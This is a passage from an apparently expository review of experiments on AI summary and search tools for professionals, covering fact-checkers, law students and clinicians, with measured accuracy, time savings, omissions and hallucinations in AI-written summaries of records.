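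Both versions raised the share of correct choices from 33% to 57%. Messages to the group brought out the most information, while private messages seemed better at turning it into correct choices. Córdova and colleagues suggest that a private message can repeat a colleague's fact to the person most inclined to dismiss it. But the numbers behind this idea are small, and the difference between 11 of 13 and 16 of 23 could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.44).

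It is also unclear how much of the overall gain came from better reasoning. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a facilitator could raise the score just by helping people agree. Groups with either version of the facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. With private messages, 15 of the 26 correct groups had at most one member who had seen enough to identify the best candidate. The others may have followed that member or gone along with a popular choice that happened to be right.

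Several differences could explain why one experiment improved decisions and the other did not. Alsobay and colleagues gave all five members the same wrong favourite, while Córdova and colleagues gave each member a different one, so no group began with a mistaken majority. Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model that chose when to intervene and could challenge a consensus. They told participants the exact rule for a right answer and instructed the model to list how many exceptional ratings each candidate had, so participants could read most of the arithmetic they needed from the model's summary. Asylum claims and diagnoses have no such rule, so people would have much more to work out even if a tool collected the same amount of information.

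### Whether people do better with AI than either does alone

These experiments cover only a few kinds of decision. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 74 studies, most of them about AI systems older than today's language models. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

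The team has since updated the work with studies of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, few of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from far fewer results (171 of 1,955) because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

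Neither average is much use for judging a particular summary tool. The researchers combined speed, accuracy and creative quality, so an experiment in which people only finished sooner could count as an improvement. Gains over people working alone also tended to be larger in smaller experiments, which can mean that disappointing results went unpublished. For someone deciding whether to buy a tool, it is probably more useful to know that outperforming an unaided professional is a fairly easy test to pass.

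In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI system's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of a missed diagnosis. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lungs, the best policy involved a radiologist in about half the cases when the cost of a missed diagnosis was very high. In most of those cases, the radiologist would work without seeing the prediction. In an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol later called for a clear separation of roles between AI systems and radiologists.

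Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is encouraging for context-gathering, which divides work in this way. But experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways too, and the researchers treat the finding as an idea to test. Dividing the work also helps less if both sides make the same mistakes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), an analysis of seven clinical datasets, links success partly to keeping human and AI errors from coinciding. A professional who relies on an AI summary will tend to share its errors, because they have little other information that would reveal them.

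### How results may change with repeated use

Most of this evidence comes from people who had barely used the tool. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten studies gave that feedback. In those, people with AI did slightly better than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = 0.12). In the rest, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study assigned feedback at random.

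The difference was larger when the AI system explained its answers: g was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, although the second figure comes from only 24 results. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can learn whether to believe them. If so, professionals may gain less from experience than the experiments with feedback suggest. Caseworkers may get little feedback, and could use a summary tool for years without learning when to distrust it.

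Experience can also make people less careful or less skilled. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how users' behaviour changes over time. They define four effects that a trial could measure. In an invented example, a professional is right in 70% of cases before ever using a tool, 78% on first using it, 72% after a year of regular use, and 66% if they then lose access to it.

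| Effect | Comparison | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never having used the tool | +8 |
| Habituation | Regular use against first use | −6 |
| Global | Regular use against never having used the tool | +2 |
| Skilling | Losing the tool after regular use against never having used it | −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A short trial of this tool would measure a gain of eight points, but the lasting gain is two. The habituation effect could also be positive if users learned which parts of the output to check.

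A longer trial can also mislead if it switches the tool on and off at random from case to case, because the same people then work both with and without it. After a year, such a trial might compare 72% with 66% and report a gain of six points when the true gain was two, because using the tool had lowered people's unaided performance. Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning people at random to one of four patterns: always having the tool, never having it, starting at different times, or stopping at different times. They developed the design for algorithms that recommend a single action, but say the same concerns apply to generative AI. In a trial of a summary tool, the people who stop using it would show whether professionals can still find what matters in a full record after a year of reading summaries.

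## Fact-checkers and law students given extracts, summaries or verdicts

A tool that searches a record can give an extract in the original words, a summary, or a verdict, which is the tool's own answer based on what it found. The cockpit experiments suggested that a verdict does more damage when the tool is wrong, but they used icing displays, which contain no passages to quote. Researchers have since run experiments with written material in which only the form of the help changes.

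### Quotations with and without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The crowdworkers, whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, could search the web themselves. An AI assistant had already researched each sentence 50 times. Each time, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, wrote its reasoning about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of the assistant's confidence.

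Across 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and unaided individuals 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers compared forms of help on these harder sentences, using ten separate groups that averaged 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's output.

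| Shown to participants | Accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 69.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) | 73.3% |
| Quotations and reasoning | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
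| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

A "clear" change here means a statistically significant difference from the unaided group. The two separate figures for that group imply an overall accuracy closer to 67% than 69.3%, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

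Quotations were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy. People who saw the full output did even better when the assistant was right, but they tended to accept its mistakes. A verdict without support did no clear harm, perhaps because it gave people little reason to abandon their own research. A wrong verdict was more persuasive when it came with reasoning or a confidence score. The opposing arguments had no effect. They were twice as long as any other form of help, and many participants may have ignored them.

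The best form of help probably depends on how often the tool is right. On these sentences, showing people the quotations, reasoning and verdict together gained them 14.7 points when the verdict was right. The verdict was right 60.5% of the time, so a loss of 22.5 points in the remaining cases would cancel the gain. If the loss was that large, and gains and losses stayed the same on other sentences, the full output would help more than the quotations alone once the verdict was right about 79% of the time. This rough estimate fits the finding that some other forms of help did better than quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident. Hiding the verdict is therefore most useful on hard cases, which are also where a professional's judgement matters most.

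The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Nine forms of help were compared, so one could easily have reached the quotations' p = 0.023 by chance. In a later round with more practised participants, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer helped. The full output, including the verdict and confidence, now cut people's overall odds of a right answer by about a quarter. The crowdworkers had become good enough that the assistant could add little but could still mislead them. The same may be true of experienced professionals.

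Jain and colleagues also did not measure how people cope with misleading quotations, which a caseworker would face if a tool quoted the wrong passages from an asylum interview. They sorted the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was wrong. Sometimes the assistant found good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and in those cases hiding the conclusion removes the error and keeps the evidence.

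The researchers also used the assistant's confidence to divide the work. The AI system judged the sentences it was sure about, and people judged the other 280. Accuracy across the full set was 87.7% for the AI system alone, 89.3% when several unaided people voted on each of the 280, and 91.3% when the voters saw quotations. Some of that last improvement may have come from practice, since earlier participants could take part again. The approach may not transfer well to other work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covered several kinds of task and reported that combining human and AI judgements gained only 0.4 points over AI alone. People were right and the AI system was wrong on just 8.9% of the items, which left little to gain.

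### Highlighting and summaries of legal complaints

Highlighting marks a passage without removing it from its surroundings, as quoting does. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared highlighting with summaries in an experiment with 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about them with the text still on the screen. One of the four groups had no AI help, and the others had highlighting, a one-sentence summary, or both.

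The model came from the information company Thomson Reuters, whose editors already used it to draft summaries of complaints. The highlighting showed how much each word had influenced the summary, with darker blue for more influence. Nobody had trained the model to highlight words that would help a reader. The students took part between January and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the results are weak evidence of how good a current model's summary would be.

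Students without AI took an average of 22 minutes, and those with highlighting alone took just under 16, a reduction of 30%. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with highlighting alone, though the second difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that adding a summary loses some of the time that highlighting saves.

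Nielsen and colleagues used several measures of quality:

- the share of factual questions that students answered correctly
- their rating of whether the plaintiff should win
- the length, reading level and originality of their written reasons, as signs of effort
- whether they scrolled to the end of the complaint

None of these differed significantly between the groups. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 85.4% with both forms of help to 87.7% with the summary alone. The researchers also tested whether the scores were equivalent, but they allowed a difference of half a standard deviation, about seven percentage points here. The test therefore could not rule out a loss of three or four points, which would be serious in a law firm.

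The study also measured how well students found facts better than how well they judged a case. The researchers found that AI help did not shift students' views of who should win, which is evidence against a framing effect. But there was no right answer to compare those views with, so the study could have missed a group judging the merits badly.

The summaries had little chance to show an effect. One stated only that a company had used misleading information to collect a debt, but the questions were about details such as the state where the company had an address for service, so students had to return to the complaint. The students also saw only good summaries, because the researchers chose from the 58 complaints, out of a sample of 100, whose summaries two lawyers had both judged fit to publish.

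It is unclear why the highlighting worked. In a companion study, it did not change the share of time that readers spent on each part of a complaint, so it apparently did not draw them away from unmarked passages. An earlier trial with two legal editors suggests that highlighting can also help people check AI summaries. It cut the average time the editors took to check a summary against a complaint from 148 to 83 seconds, while marking the words that appeared in both texts saved no time. Two editors are far too few to settle the matter, but quicker verification would be valuable because the effort of checking limits many summary tools.

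Summaries did better where they replaced a longer text. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), crowdworkers used either the standard evidence or a language model's summary of it to judge whether statements were true. Accuracy was similar, and workers with summaries made nearly twice as many judgements in the same time. This is one of the few direct measurements of whether decisions suffer when a summary replaces the source. The researchers concluded that the summaries had kept the critical information, but similar accuracy doesn't quite show that, because people who skim the full evidence may miss the same details that a summary leaves out. Paid crowdworkers have good reason to hurry, so their accuracy with the full evidence is easier for a summary to match than a careful reader's would be.

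Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary web search with search that used a language model to write the answer. People using the language model finished sooner and decided about as accurately as those using web search when its information was correct, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped people notice the errors and decide more accurately, without affecting the other outcomes. This highlighting warned readers, whereas the colour in the legal experiment marked influential words. A summary tool could use highlighting for either purpose, so readers would need to know which one it meant.

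### Summaries that change the tone

A summary can also mislead without containing a factual error. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work on altered tone described earlier, added newer models and an experiment with readers. Across six models, the summary's tone differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases, up from 21.86% in the first version. The increase came from the two added models, both newer than most of the others. On news interviews, the tone changed in 45.9% of summaries by Qwen3-4B and 41.9% of those by Gemma-3-27B, compared with 22% to 26% for the original four models.

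Some of the measured changes in tone are probably labelling errors. In their replies to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported that GPT-4o-mini, the model they used to label tone, matched customers' star ratings for 92% of a sample of reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, about 15% of review-summary pairs would contain at least one wrong label, close to the rate of change measured for some models on product reviews. Errors on a review and its summary would often coincide, so the noise is probably lower than 15%.

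A change of tone can also be reasonable. One reviewer of a tablet computer praised it at length, complained about its storage, and ended by saying they were returning it. GPT-3.5's summary kept some praise, all the main complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the study counted this as a change of framing, but someone deciding whether to buy the tablet might well think the summary captured the most important fact. A peer reviewer of the study raised this objection and also pointed out that it did not compare the models with human summarisers. The researchers agreed that they could not say whether people would have done better.

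UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment with 70 people. Participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios, or summaries in which a model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. They said they would buy the product in about 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original. The paper and the university both describe this as being "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

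This is good evidence that framing can change a choice, but much weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary summaries. In the first version's results for four models, between 3.7% and 4.0% of review summaries changed the tone from neutral or negative to positive. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points and no other summary had an effect, the average increase would be a little over one point. The more common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, which might make people less likely to buy. The experiment also had no group that read summaries that kept the review's tone, so some of the effect could have come from reading a short, tidy text instead of a rambling one.

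The paper's 60% hallucination rate comes from a separate test, in which models had to judge news stories published after their training had ended. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* mistakenly reported it as the rate when the models were asked about the products.

The readers were consumers making imaginary purchases, with no training in weighing evidence and nothing to lose by being wrong. A caseworker or doctor may look past a summary's tone, or may be too busy to do so. Alessa suggested to Live Science that altered framing could affect how people see a patient or a school applicant, which is plausible but untested here. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser and keep the original sentiment, it changed the tone about as often as before. The rate fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on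 reviews.

### Early AI use and later unaided work

Law students who use AI to digest their sources might understand them less well when they later have to work alone. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota Law School expected this, and tested it in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). Their experiment had about 100 second- and third-year students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft, describes its four stages:

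| Task | Time allowed | Early-AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine five legal sources into a memo setting out a rule | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without sources or notes | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a new client's case, using the earlier memo | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

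The topic was an obscure part of property law, chosen so that students would have to learn it from the sources. Students with AI wrote better first memos and finished sooner. They scored no worse than the other group on the multiple-choice questions, which measured understanding. They then applied the rule to the new case better, even though neither group had AI for that task.

In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz attributes the improvement to a stronger understanding of the legal framework. More simply, the gain may have come mostly from the students' first memos, which they had beside them when they applied the rule. The early-AI group had better memos. The questions students answered without notes showed no loss of understanding, but six questions in ten minutes could miss a fairly large difference in either direction.

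Either explanation is encouraging for professionals who decide from prepared material. The second memo required students to identify the strengths and weaknesses of a client's position and answer counterarguments, which is much closer to a real decision than finding an address in a complaint. Better preparation led to better work by people reasoning without AI. But the students had the five sources and up to 75 minutes to shape the memo with the model's help. A caseworker who receives a finished summary has taken no part in writing it, so may know much less about what it leaves out.

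AI was less useful in the final revision, which students did under tight time pressure and which often made their work slightly worse. Midwest Frontier AI also reports that AI improved the weakest students' work but could make the strongest students' work worse. An average gain may therefore hide a loss among the people an organisation trusts with its hardest cases. The researchers cautioned that a short experiment cannot show whether years of relying on AI would cause lawyers to lose skills or never develop them.

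People did even more of the gathering themselves in a smaller study, *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026). They chose between two options by uncovering facts one at a time, took notes on what seemed important, and could ask a language model to condense those notes. One version of the summary gave the overall meaning and another kept the details. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants decided more accurately and felt more confident with this help, especially when useful facts turned up unpredictably. The detailed version encouraged people to search more widely, while the overall-meaning version helped them combine what they had found more efficiently. The form of a summary can therefore affect both how much more evidence people look for and how they interpret what they already have. When a tool searches on its own and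 delivers one summary at the end, the user can't use that summary to adjust the search while it is under way.

### Why extracts may protect judgement

Extracts have some advantages that do not depend on the reader's skill. Software can check that a quotation matches the source exactly, which rules out fabrication within the quoted words. An exact quotation also keeps a doctor's "possibly" or a claimant's "I think it was March", which a summary might leave out, so that the remark is stated as fact. A quotation gives the reader a precise place to start checking, as citations do in hospital search tools.

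Extracts may also change how people think. A fact-checker who reads a quotation still has to work out what follows from it, as a pilot does with a status display. That would explain why people in the experiment by Jain and colleagues benefited from the assistant's research without adopting its mistakes, though the experiment did not measure their reasoning directly.

However, an extract can mislead even when it quotes exactly, because the reader cannot see what it leaves out. Suppose an asylum claimant gives two different dates for an arrest and explains twenty pages later that the first was the date of a police summons. A tool that quotes both dates without the explanation has invented nothing and offered no opinion, but the caseworker may still conclude that the claimant is lying. The caseworker may also be more confident of this than after reading a summary, because the extract uses the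 claimant's own words.

The experiments do not show how often this would happen, because the people who did well with extracts or highlighting could also read beyond them. The fact-checkers could search the web, and the law students had the whole complaint on the screen. An advantage of highlighting is that the unmarked passage about the summons would still be in the transcript, where a caseworker reading through it might find it. But someone who reads only the dark blue words is in much the same position as someone given an extract.

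Keeping the source in view also limits how much time a tool can save. Highlighting saved the law students 30% of their time, whereas replacing an hour's reading with a five-minute summary saves more than 90%. An organisation that buys a tool to clear a backlog will be tempted by the larger saving, most of which comes from not reading the source.

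## Clinicians using AI to search and summarise hospital records

Some hospital tools link each statement in an AI-written answer to the passage it came from, to make checking quicker. Duke University's health system built one called Scout and tested it in a randomised trial (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026, *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*). The researchers timed the work and experts graded the finished product, a combination that few studies of AI context-gathering in medicine have used.

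### How Scout searches a record

A clinician types a request in ordinary language, and a language model called the orchestrator works out which parts of the patient's record it needs. If the answer is in written notes, the orchestrator calls a single note-reading agent, which fetches the notes and picks out the useful passages. For a harder request, it plans several steps and gives each to a separate agent, such as one for laboratory results or one for medicines. To show how a drug affected a patient's blood tests, for example, Scout can look up when a doctor ordered the drug and then retrieve the test results from the relevant period.

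Each agent keeps the ID of every note or result it uses and passes it on to the final answer, so every claim can link to its source. For a claim taken from a note, the clinician can open an "evidence card" that shows the original passage.

The links help a reader check what the answer contains, but do little to reveal what it leaves out.

### The Scout trial

Seven senior physicians from different specialties each wrote a task that clinicians in their field do regularly, and chose ten patients whose records they knew. The cancer task, for instance, was to fill in a template with the type and stage of the tumour, earlier treatments and similar facts. The template was for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss a patient's treatment.

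Twenty participants who did not know the patients each completed ten cases in one specialty, making 200 cases from 70 records. Each participant used Scout for either the first five cases or the last five, chosen at random, and only the hospital's record system for the other five. This crossover design compares participants with themselves, so differences in reading speed between them cannot skew the result.

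The average time per case fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. Participants timed themselves, and their times included waiting for Scout and checking its output.

The physician who had written each task then graded the finished templates from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones came from Scout users. Gao and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to check whether templates completed with Scout scored worse than those completed without it by more than a preset margin of half a point. Scout would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores lay above −0.5.

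| Grade (0–10) | Record system alone | With Scout | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

Scout passed on all three and clearly improved completeness. On the grading scale, a 7 for completeness means a moderately important item is missing and an 8 means only secondary items are, so clinicians searching by hand were often leaving out something that mattered.

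The margin is reasonable for an average, but a small fall in an average can include rare, serious failures. The accuracy interval allows for a fall of 0.2 points, which would result if one template in five dropped by a single point, or if one in 25 dropped from 8 to 3. A grade of 3 means the work is misleading and could cause harm if nobody checked the record.

The researchers also checked Scout's own output for errors by having a language model split the 70 answers into separate claims and compare each with the record. The model reported 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, and found neither in 47 of the answers. People then checked all 187 claims from five of the patients. Of the 17 claims the model had flagged, 11 were supported and two were true but badly cited, which left four wrong claims, or about 2% of the total. The errors in this sample included outdated findings that later notes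 contradicted.

### From a completed template to a treatment decision

Gao and colleagues asked participants to verify their work and to stop the clock only when they would be comfortable with someone reviewing it for further action. The trial therefore measured Scout combined with deliberate checking. People in a busy clinic may check less, which would save more time but let more errors through.

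The templates also specified what participants should look for. Scout can search for a cancer's stage when someone asks for it. The trial provides less evidence about facts that nobody thought to request, such as a note that the patient has stopped taking a blood thinner.

The graders had written the tasks themselves, so they knew the patients well enough to notice a missing fact. But only one physician graded each task, so that physician's expectations defined a good answer. The graders may also have recognised some of the AI-assisted work from its wording, even though the researchers removed names and standardised the layout. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians who had not been told who wrote each summary guessed correctly 89.8% of the time. Scout users could edit their templates, which probably made the AI-assisted work harder to recognise.

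The most important limit is that nobody in the trial treated a patient. Many of the participants were preparing material for other people's decisions. Six of the 20 worked on templates for a meeting about kidney transplant candidates, and the trial did not test whether using AI would change the decisions made at such a meeting. In effect, it compared human assistants with and without AI. The psychiatry task, determining whether a patient met the criteria for treatment-resistant depression, came closer to a decision, but only two people did it.

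In a secondary result, participants rated their own performance about five points lower on a 100-point scale when they used Scout, although the graders found the work at least as good. Gao and colleagues suggest that finding information by hand makes people feel more familiar with it. The lower ratings are mildly encouraging, because a little unease is probably useful if it leads people to open the evidence cards, though it could fade as they get used to the tool.

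Duke also gave Scout to more than 200 staff, who asked it 6,641 questions between late September and the end of December 2025. They asked for a broad summary or chart review in about 54% of the questions. They asked for clinical reasoning or decision support in another 567 (about 9%), so some were already using a search tool for advice. The difference between search and advice also matters under US rules on clinical software.

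### Missing facts and invented ones

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, San Diego physicians tested a summary tool from Epic, a large American supplier of record systems. Ten of them commented on 147 summaries, reporting missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other false statements five times.

Some of the gaps reflect old technology. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 English words, for the notes and the summary together. One physician complained that only two notes fitted. But the researchers counted the 27 complaints about this limit separately. A larger limit would not fix other cases, in which the tool left out facts that were in its input. For example, one summary did not mention that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, although this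 was in one of the summarised notes.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of its most serious false statement, which changed the severity of a narrowed aortic valve. In the main text, the summary changed "moderate" to "severe", which is the version given earlier. According to the physician's comment, reproduced in a table, the cardiology note recorded severe narrowing and the summary described it as moderate. The comment is the more direct evidence. It also describes the more worrying error, because a doctor who believes the narrowing is moderate may put off treatment that the patient needs.

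The 46 and the five count only what physicians noticed and reported, so they don't measure how often these errors occurred. Physicians probably missed more omissions than false statements.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) found omissions in 47% of 100 GPT-4 summaries and hallucinations in 42%. The hallucination figure is partly a side effect of privacy rules, because in 15 instances the model filled in words that had been removed from the notes to hide identities.

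Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a live-care pilot in which 11 physicians received AI drafts for their own patients every morning for ten weeks. Feedback on 100 drafts reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Another Stanford tool, ChatEHR, lets staff ask questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) estimated that its summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. The automated method behind these estimates checks the claims in a summary, so it cannot count omissions. Gao and colleagues used the same prompts for Scout and found that most of the flags they checked were false alarms, so the ChatEHR figures may also be too high.

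| Study | Who or what looked for errors | Omissions | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* | Physicians trying the tool | 46 reports on 147 summaries | 5 reports on 147 summaries |
| Williams and colleagues | Reviewers comparing summaries with notes | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
| Stanford University | Physicians treating the patients | 25% of summaries | 2% of summaries |
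| Shah and colleagues | A language model | Not counted | 0.73 per summary |
| Gao and colleagues | A language model | Not counted | 0.38 per answer |

The number of omissions a study finds depends heavily on how thoroughly someone looks for them. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built a program to look for omissions. They trained it on 5,000 hospital stays from before AI summaries were common, so that it learned which sentences in a record clinicians tend to include in their own summaries. For a new patient, the program picks the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to include. A language model then checks whether the AI summary covers each one, and the program lists any that are missing.

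Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each. On average, 5.6 of the ten were confirmed as clinically meaningful omissions by at least one clinician. Stanford's physicians had reported omissions in only a quarter of the drafts they read without such a list. The model and patients were different, but much of the gap is probably because the list pointed clinicians to the missing sentences.

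The higher figure may also be too high. The researchers gave reviewers an explanation of each fact's background, and almost any fact can seem worth including when seen on its own with such an explanation. They did not run the same test on summaries written by clinicians, which might have done no better. A program that learns from clinicians' habits will also tend to miss whatever clinicians routinely leave out. Still, each summary costs at most 13 cents and takes less than 20 seconds, so the program is an inexpensive way to get a list of places to look.

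In one case from the Stanford pilot, every statement in the draft was true, but it left out important context. According to the draft, a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could easily have assumed that the tablets were a continuation of the treatment. One physician judged that the draft could cause moderate harm, although independent reviewers later saw no risk.

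TechTarget quotes the Stanford researchers' conclusion that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review and did not alter immediate management decisions". That conclusion can cover only omissions that a physician identified. The reviewing physicians were treating the patients, so they had a good chance of noticing a gap. A family doctor who receives the finished summary a week later has far less to compare it with. The omissions included diagnostic doubts and alternative diagnoses, which the next doctor might need.

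### Clinicians' own summaries

Clinicians leave things out too, and in one blinded comparison they did worse than GPT-4o. Emergency doctors usually open their notes with a "one-liner", a sentence giving the patient's relevant history and reason for coming. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, had GPT-4o write one-liners for 99 past visits in San Francisco. Emergency physicians then compared each with the treating doctor's version.

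On a five-point scale, the AI sentences scored higher than the doctors' for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). Overall, the graders preferred the AI sentence in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, with 11 ties, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison favoured the model because the graders judged both sentences against the same earlier hospital notes that the model had received. The treating doctors had also spoken to and examined the patient, so graders could mistake details learned at the bedside for inventions. Golchini and colleagues dropped 12 cases in which the two sentences described different complaints, but say the remaining gap is probably an upper bound on the model's advantage.

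The graders' comments suggest why accuracy alone did not determine which sentence they preferred. Some preferred the doctor's sentence because it made a useful connection, such as linking a patient's abdominal pain to a history of drug-resistant bacteria in the urine. In another case, the grader had no preference between two sentences that both reported a blood clot in a brain vein, which doctors had suspected at first but the final scan did not appear to show.

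In early tests, the model also presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and attributed old test results to the current visit. The researchers reduced these errors by adding three similar cases to the prompt as examples, but did not eliminate them. An old normal result that appears to be today's could falsely reassure a doctor deciding what to investigate.

The New York study described earlier found that editing does not necessarily remove such errors. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports that junior doctors changed 31.5% of the text in AI drafts and 44.8% in physicians' drafts. Light editing can mean that a draft was good or that it read well enough for its errors to survive, though hospitals sometimes take it as a sign of quality.

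### The time spent checking

In breast surgery, checking AI summaries took up most of the time they might have saved. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, Park, Sather and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o tool at a Boston hospital on scanned records from other hospitals. Physician assistants there normally read these records and write a history before the surgeon sees the patient.

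Staff reported errors in 25 of 62 AI summaries, or 40%. In 13 of the 25, clinicians who reviewed the reports judged that the error could affect treatment. The serious errors included naming the wrong breast, calling abnormal cells cancer, and omitting that a marker left at the biopsy site had moved. One summary listed the armpit as clear of disease, although none of the scans had covered it.

Even so, staff gave 84% of the summaries a high score for accuracy. But they gave 45% a low score for thoroughness, and most of the errors about scans were omissions. An earlier test on 50 charts had found similarly uneven results. The tool stated the tumour's cell type correctly in 97.6% of biopsy reports but gave complete information for only 44.4% of MRI scans, so a surgeon's good experience with its pathology summaries would not be a good reason to trust its imaging summaries.

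The order in which the surgeons read adds to the risk. Three of the six surveyed said they read the assistant's history before opening the chart, and the other three said they sometimes did. An error the assistant missed would therefore shape how a surgeon read everything else.

Most of the staff who answered the final survey were neutral about whether the tool saved time. One said that "proofing" was an extra step they hadn't needed when they wrote the history themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a similar result from a pilot with three physicians. The physicians changed about 8% of the AI drafts, but review took as long as before because they still had to verify everything.

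Clinicians' impressions of time saved are unreliable. Stanford's physicians thought each draft saved them more than ten minutes, but the saving measured from computer logs was three minutes at most. The researchers think the physicians overestimated because correcting a draft feels like less work than writing one. The physicians also reported less burnout, which is a benefit, but a hospital that planned its staffing around saving ten minutes per patient would leave them far too little time.

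Scout may have saved more time partly because it links to exact passages, whereas the breast surgery tool cited a file and page number. Scout's users also had to find scattered facts about patients they had never met, which is slow by hand. The saving was measured in a controlled trial with self-timed tasks, so it may differ on a working ward.

### Tests closer to the decision

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) measured whether doctors understood a patient as well with an AI summary as without one. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight heart-failure patients. They had only the record for half of the patients, and the record plus an AI summary with references for the other half.

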